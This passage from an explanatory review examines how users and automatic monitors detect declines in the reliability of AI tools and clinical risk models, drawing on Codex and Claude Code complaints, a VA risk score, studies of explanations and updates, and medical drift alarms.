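OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming assistant Codex and reached a different conclusion. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that the Codex team had found no "conclusive large issue" behind the perceived decline. The team had seen increasing public reports that Codex performed less well around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025, although its own use and main product statistics showed no immediate sign of trouble.

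The team did find several small faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse in tests, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer affected less than 0.25% of sessions. People were also using Codex differently. They had connected more external tools to it, and a growing share of sessions used automatic summaries. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, Codex summarises it and continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance drops with each further summary in the same session.

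A change in how people use a system can lower its success rate even if the model stays the same. In an example with invented numbers, a system succeeds 90% of the time in sessions without a summary and 70% of the time in sessions with one. If the share of sessions with a summary rises from 10% to 40%, overall success falls from 88% to 82%. Users who reported worse results and a developer who said the model had not become worse would both be right.

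An investigation that finds no large fault may still have missed one. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch reports tracing another bug in January 2026. It had been in the program since a release on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings, and went unexplained for 99 days despite an investigation by a full-time team. This is the user's own account, and a bug introduced in October could not have started a decline that began with the September launch.

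Some users would complain even if nothing had changed. The strictest version of the pen-and-paper CUSUM detector in the earlier table gives a false alarm about once every 4,280 outcomes. If 100,000 people each saw 50 outcomes a day from a system that stayed 90% reliable, and all of them used that version, they would get nearly 1,200 false alarms a day. The people who got them could easily find each other online, while users with ordinary results have no reason to post. A large number of complaints is therefore not necessarily evidence of a decline. A rise in complaints is better evidence, provided the number of users hasn't also risen and people aren't complaining because they saw others complain.

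The forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* shows how little an individual user can tell about changes to a model. One user who also thought the model had gotten worse went back to older models for most work. Later, a participant reported that the model was now catching errors but could not tell whether the issue had been fixed.

### A risk score in a changing population

Medical records allow a better comparison, because they eventually show who became ill. The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs score to predict which of its primary care patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) covers 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans. The score went into use in January 2019, and the researchers recalculated it with the original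 formula for every year from 2016 to 2020.

The main analysis covered veterans whose scores were in the top tenth. At the start, 18.3% of this group were hospitalized or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% at the end. The change corresponds to about 18,000 additional false positives.

The paper's yearly counts look more like a late drop than the drift named in its title. Between 18% and 19% of flagged veterans had the predicted outcome for the 2016, 2017 and 2018 scores, then 16% for 2019 and 14% for 2020. The researchers used each December's scores and measured outcomes the following March, so the first drop coincides with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

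Most of the drop could also have happened without the score getting worse at ranking patients. The score always flags about a tenth of veterans, and it caught about 48% of those who went into hospital or died both at the start and at the end. But these outcomes became rarer, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of veterans. If the score still flags a tenth of veterans and catches 48% of the outcomes, that fall alone lowers the share of correct flags from 18.2% to 14.4%.

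Overall accuracy was 89.9% in both the first year and the last, because most veterans are unflagged and stay out of hospital. Whether the score became less reliable therefore depends on which outputs you count. A nurse who sees only flagged patients has a less reliable aid than before, and she would have to follow about 800 of them for 90 days each to have 100-to-1 evidence of the change. If her care keeps some of them out of hospital, their flags will also look like mistakes.

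Changes in equipment and testing can make clinical models perform worse for some patients than for others. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* examined such models after shifts involving two blood tests. For respiratory diseases, a model's ability to rank patients by risk fell by 0.12 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A doctor who treated few of these patients might not have noticed the drop.

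Not every model deteriorates. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but the paper warns against reading that figure as the share of pathology tools that will get worse.

### Failures that look like ordinary output

In the personal assistant that Wu documented, failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days without a usable warning from the automatic checks. During the 13-hour failure, the user received no replies. During the 60-day failure, backups to an external disk did not work, and Wu spent several weeks testing and rejecting six explanations. The operating system was blocking both the backups and the diagnostic tools, and the assistant's software recorded the tools' empty results as normal.

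The person using the system found about 70% of the silent failures by reading its output and thinking something was off, for example that a digest seemed shallow. The automated tests found almost none, partly because Wu included only failures that had stayed silent, which excluded anything the tests caught early.

Some failures produced text that looked normal. In one, a formatting error caused a request to fail, and the error messages ended up in the notes that a language model was supposed to summarise. The model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent it to the user as a routine report. Users can't count such failures, which Wu calls *fail-plausible*, because the output reads like a correct answer.

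The study covers one installation with one operator, who wrote the paper with help from an AI system that had also helped to build the software. It omits failures that were still undetected when the study ended, so the true longest delay may exceed 60 days. Wu also warns that an unusually attentive user may have raised the 70% figure.

### Explaining each recommendation

A user who can check the reasons for each recommendation has less need to estimate the aid's overall reliability accurately. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether showing these reasons helps with both more reliable and less reliable aids.

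In their experiment, 193 people completed 120 simulated missions. On each mission, an aid recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. Everyone saw the aid's scores for each vehicle. Half the participants also saw how it had calculated them, including which hazards on the map it had considered. The aid gave accurate information on 65% of missions for some participants and on 90% for the others. After every mission, participants learned whether its information and its recommendation had been right.

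Participants succeeded on a correct recommendation if they accepted it and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate. Those who saw only the scores succeeded less often when the aid was 65% reliable than when it was 90% reliable. With the full calculation, this difference was no longer detectable. Across both aids, showing the calculation raised success on correct recommendations from 88% to 94% and shortened correct decisions from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds.

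Seeing the calculation did not help people reject bad advice from the better aid. They rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations with the calculation and 67% without it. People who saw the calculation rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the aid that was 65% reliable, so they may have checked the better aid less carefully. This last comparison is uncertain because the reported *p* value of 0.02 matches a one-sided test and each person with the better aid saw at most 12 wrong recommendations.

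Trust was higher for the more reliable aid, at 3.1 against 2.3 on a five-point scale, and the explanations did not change it. The explanations seem to have helped people decide about individual recommendations without changing their general opinion of the aid.

Each participant's aid had the same reliability throughout, and the instructions had already described it as either "highly reliable" or "only reasonably reliable". The experiment therefore did not test how well users keep up with a sudden or gradual change. In principle, explanations should work equally well for both kinds of change, since a user can check the current recommendation without knowing how the aid performed before. But explanations help only if users look at them, and users of an aid with a long good record may be the least inclined to do so when it starts to fail.

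### A running count of recent accuracy

A display could show the aid's recent record so users don't have to remember it, for example that the aid was right in 43 of its last 50 cases. The designer has to choose how many cases to include. The table shows the effect of this choice for the radiologist's program, first when the program's accuracy falls suddenly from 90% to 70% and then when it falls by a tenth of a percentage point per image.

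| Cases in the count | Typical chance variation at 90% reliability | Images until half of a sudden fall shows | Overstatement late in the 200-image drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 10 | 1 point |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 25 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 50 | 5 points |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 100 | 10 points |

A reliability count based on a few recent cases reflects changes quickly but is erratic, while one based on many cases is steadier but slower to reflect changes, as with fast and slow learning rates. Showing both side by side would help most when reliability falls suddenly, because the two counts would soon differ.

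The display also requires a record of which outputs were right. In the laboratory, the experimenter supplies this immediately, but a radiologist may learn about a missed tumour a year later or never. Undiscovered errors aren't counted, so the display would overstate the system's reliability most when its errors are hardest to detect.

None of the experiments with changing reliability described earlier gave participants a running count. In Holland and Neyedli's feedback study, people had to keep count in their heads. A count on the screen might have helped their trust follow the aid's reliability, or they might have ignored it.

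The nearest evidence comes from the study by Desai and colleagues, in which a robot displayed its own confidence. The robot's reliability dropped during some runs, and the display changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust. A system's stated confidence is easier to show than its accuracy, since nobody has to know the right answer. But stated confidence can also become wrong through *calibration drift*. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes this as a change after which a model that states 80% confidence is no longer right 80% of the time, even if its overall accuracy holds up. Misplaced confidence can have a lasting effect on how much people rely on a system. In the experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people's bets barely recovered after a few errors made with high confidence.

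### Telling users about an update

Telling users when a program changed lets them judge the new version on its own record. This only works for sudden changes that the developer knows about. Anthropic could announce in March 2026 that Claude Code would reason less by default, because it had decided on that change, but it didn't know about the bug that made the program forget its earlier reasoning.

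An announced improvement to an AI system can still make results worse. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration. In its experiments, people learned when they could rely on a simulated aid's advice. An update then made the aid more accurate overall but introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust it, and people and the aid performed worse together.

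Suppose a doctor's program is always right on common cases, which make up 70% of her work, and right half the time on the rest. She follows it on the common cases and uses her own judgement on the rest, where she is right 80% of the time. The program alone would be right in 85% of all cases, and together they are right in 94%. An update then makes the program right in 90% of common cases and 95% of the others, or 91.5% overall. If she still follows it only on common cases, together they are right in 87% of all cases.

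Telling her that accuracy has risen from 85% to 91.5% would not help her, and might encourage her to check the common cases even less. Telling her where the errors had moved would let her reach 91.5% by following the program on everything, but that is still below the 94% she had before. Bansal and colleagues therefore proposed training the new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old one got right.

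They studied sudden changes, and the remedy they examined was a more compatible update rather than a better notice. The soil experiments of Rittenberg and colleagues come closer to testing notices, although that was not their purpose. Before each block, participants read that they were moving to a new location. But these messages did not state whether reliability had risen or fallen, and every group received them, so the experiments do not show whether the messages helped.

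Outside the laboratory, people may see a notice without changing what they do. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning setting in a dialog inside Claude Code, and later added reminders at startup and an easier way to change the setting. According to Anthropic, most users kept the new default, although others soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Some who kept it may have preferred the faster answers. The notice's effect is unknown because there was no comparison group that didn't see it.

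OpenAI added a more specific message to Codex. It warns that long conversations with repeated summaries can make the model less accurate, and it advises users to start a new conversation. This shows users when reliability is low and what they can do about it. Tibo gives no figures on how many users followed the advice.

An explanation that comes weeks late may do little to restore trust. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their Claude subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. One thanked the company for explaining but still did not trust that the problems were over. People who learn that a system was worse for a month without any announcement have good reason to be less reassured in future when no problems are announced.

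### Alarms that do the counting

Unlike a person, who may get bored or busy, an automatic alarm can check every output. Some alarms compare predictions with what later happened. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a system that continually updates its record of how well predicted risks match outcomes, and raises a flag when the error passes a threshold. Like a human observer, the system can detect changes sooner only by raising more false alarms, but it can combine cases from a whole hospital. If 20 radiologists use the same program, their pooled record grows 20 times as fast as any one person's.

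When outcomes take a long time to arrive, a monitoring system can track a model's inputs instead. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) gives an example from Clalit Health Services in Israel, which used a model with 48 inputs to predict who would be admitted to hospital within a year. In March 2023, Clalit switched to a new kit for one blood test. The laboratory change was sudden, but the model used each patient's most recent result, so its inputs changed gradually as patients were retested. The monitoring system flagged the shift in mid-2023. Monitoring based on the year's outcomes could not have detected it before 2024.

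But a change in the inputs does not always make predictions worse. The researchers only simulated the new kit's effect on the model's predictions, so the alarm detected a possible cause of lost reliability without measuring a loss. An alarm that tracks outcomes can also use the wrong measure. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model ranked patients by their risk of admission as well as it had in training, or slightly better (0.875 against 0.860 on a scale from 0.5 to 1). Yet its average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. An alarm based on the ranking would not have gone off, even while the staff who plan beds were seeing these errors.

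Some useful alarms are simple counts. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology programs that together run more than 10,000 times a week. A weekly count showed that two of them had stopped running. In one case, someone had changed the text that describes a type of scan, so the scans no longer reached the program. Another count, of how often radiologists responded to a program's results, rose far above its limit, but the cause was a new user who had clicked on the wrong results.

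Unlike the other remedies, these alarms were tested on real changes, both abrupt and gradual. But none of the reports measured whether an alarm brought users' trust or dependence closer to the system's actual reliability, and the users may never have heard about the alarms.

Alarms can also fail silently. Wu found that 67 of the assistant's automatic checks had been running empty commands for months and reporting success each time. Someone who relies on an alarm has reason to stop counting errors, and may notice a decline later than they would have without one. Wu tested each new alarm by deliberately breaking the system, and set aside half an hour a week to read the output as an ordinary user would.

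When nobody reviews an aid's output in the normal course of work, people may have to check some of it specifically to learn whether its reliability has changed. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers programs that clear X-rays without a radiologist and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images. Detecting a change this way can take many rereadings. If the program's missed abnormalities rose from 1 to 3 per 1,000 cleared images, an ideal observer would need about 3,500 rereadings for the evidence to favor the higher rate by 100 to 1. If radiologists reread one image in 20, the program would have cleared about 71,000 images by then.

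### Duties to monitor after release

Regulators expect manufacturers to do some of this work. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires them to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life. In the United States, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), the Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for medical software stress continued evaluation, including statistically valid monitoring in actual use. The agency also accepts a *predetermined change control plan*, which, according to *PRIME 2.0*, lets a manufacturer set out future modifications in advance and avoid a new application for each one. In practice, monitoring is less systematic. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that the monitoring of radiology AI often consists of informal feedback from users,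 occasional audits and reports of harm, so many hospitals still rely on clinicians to notice drift.
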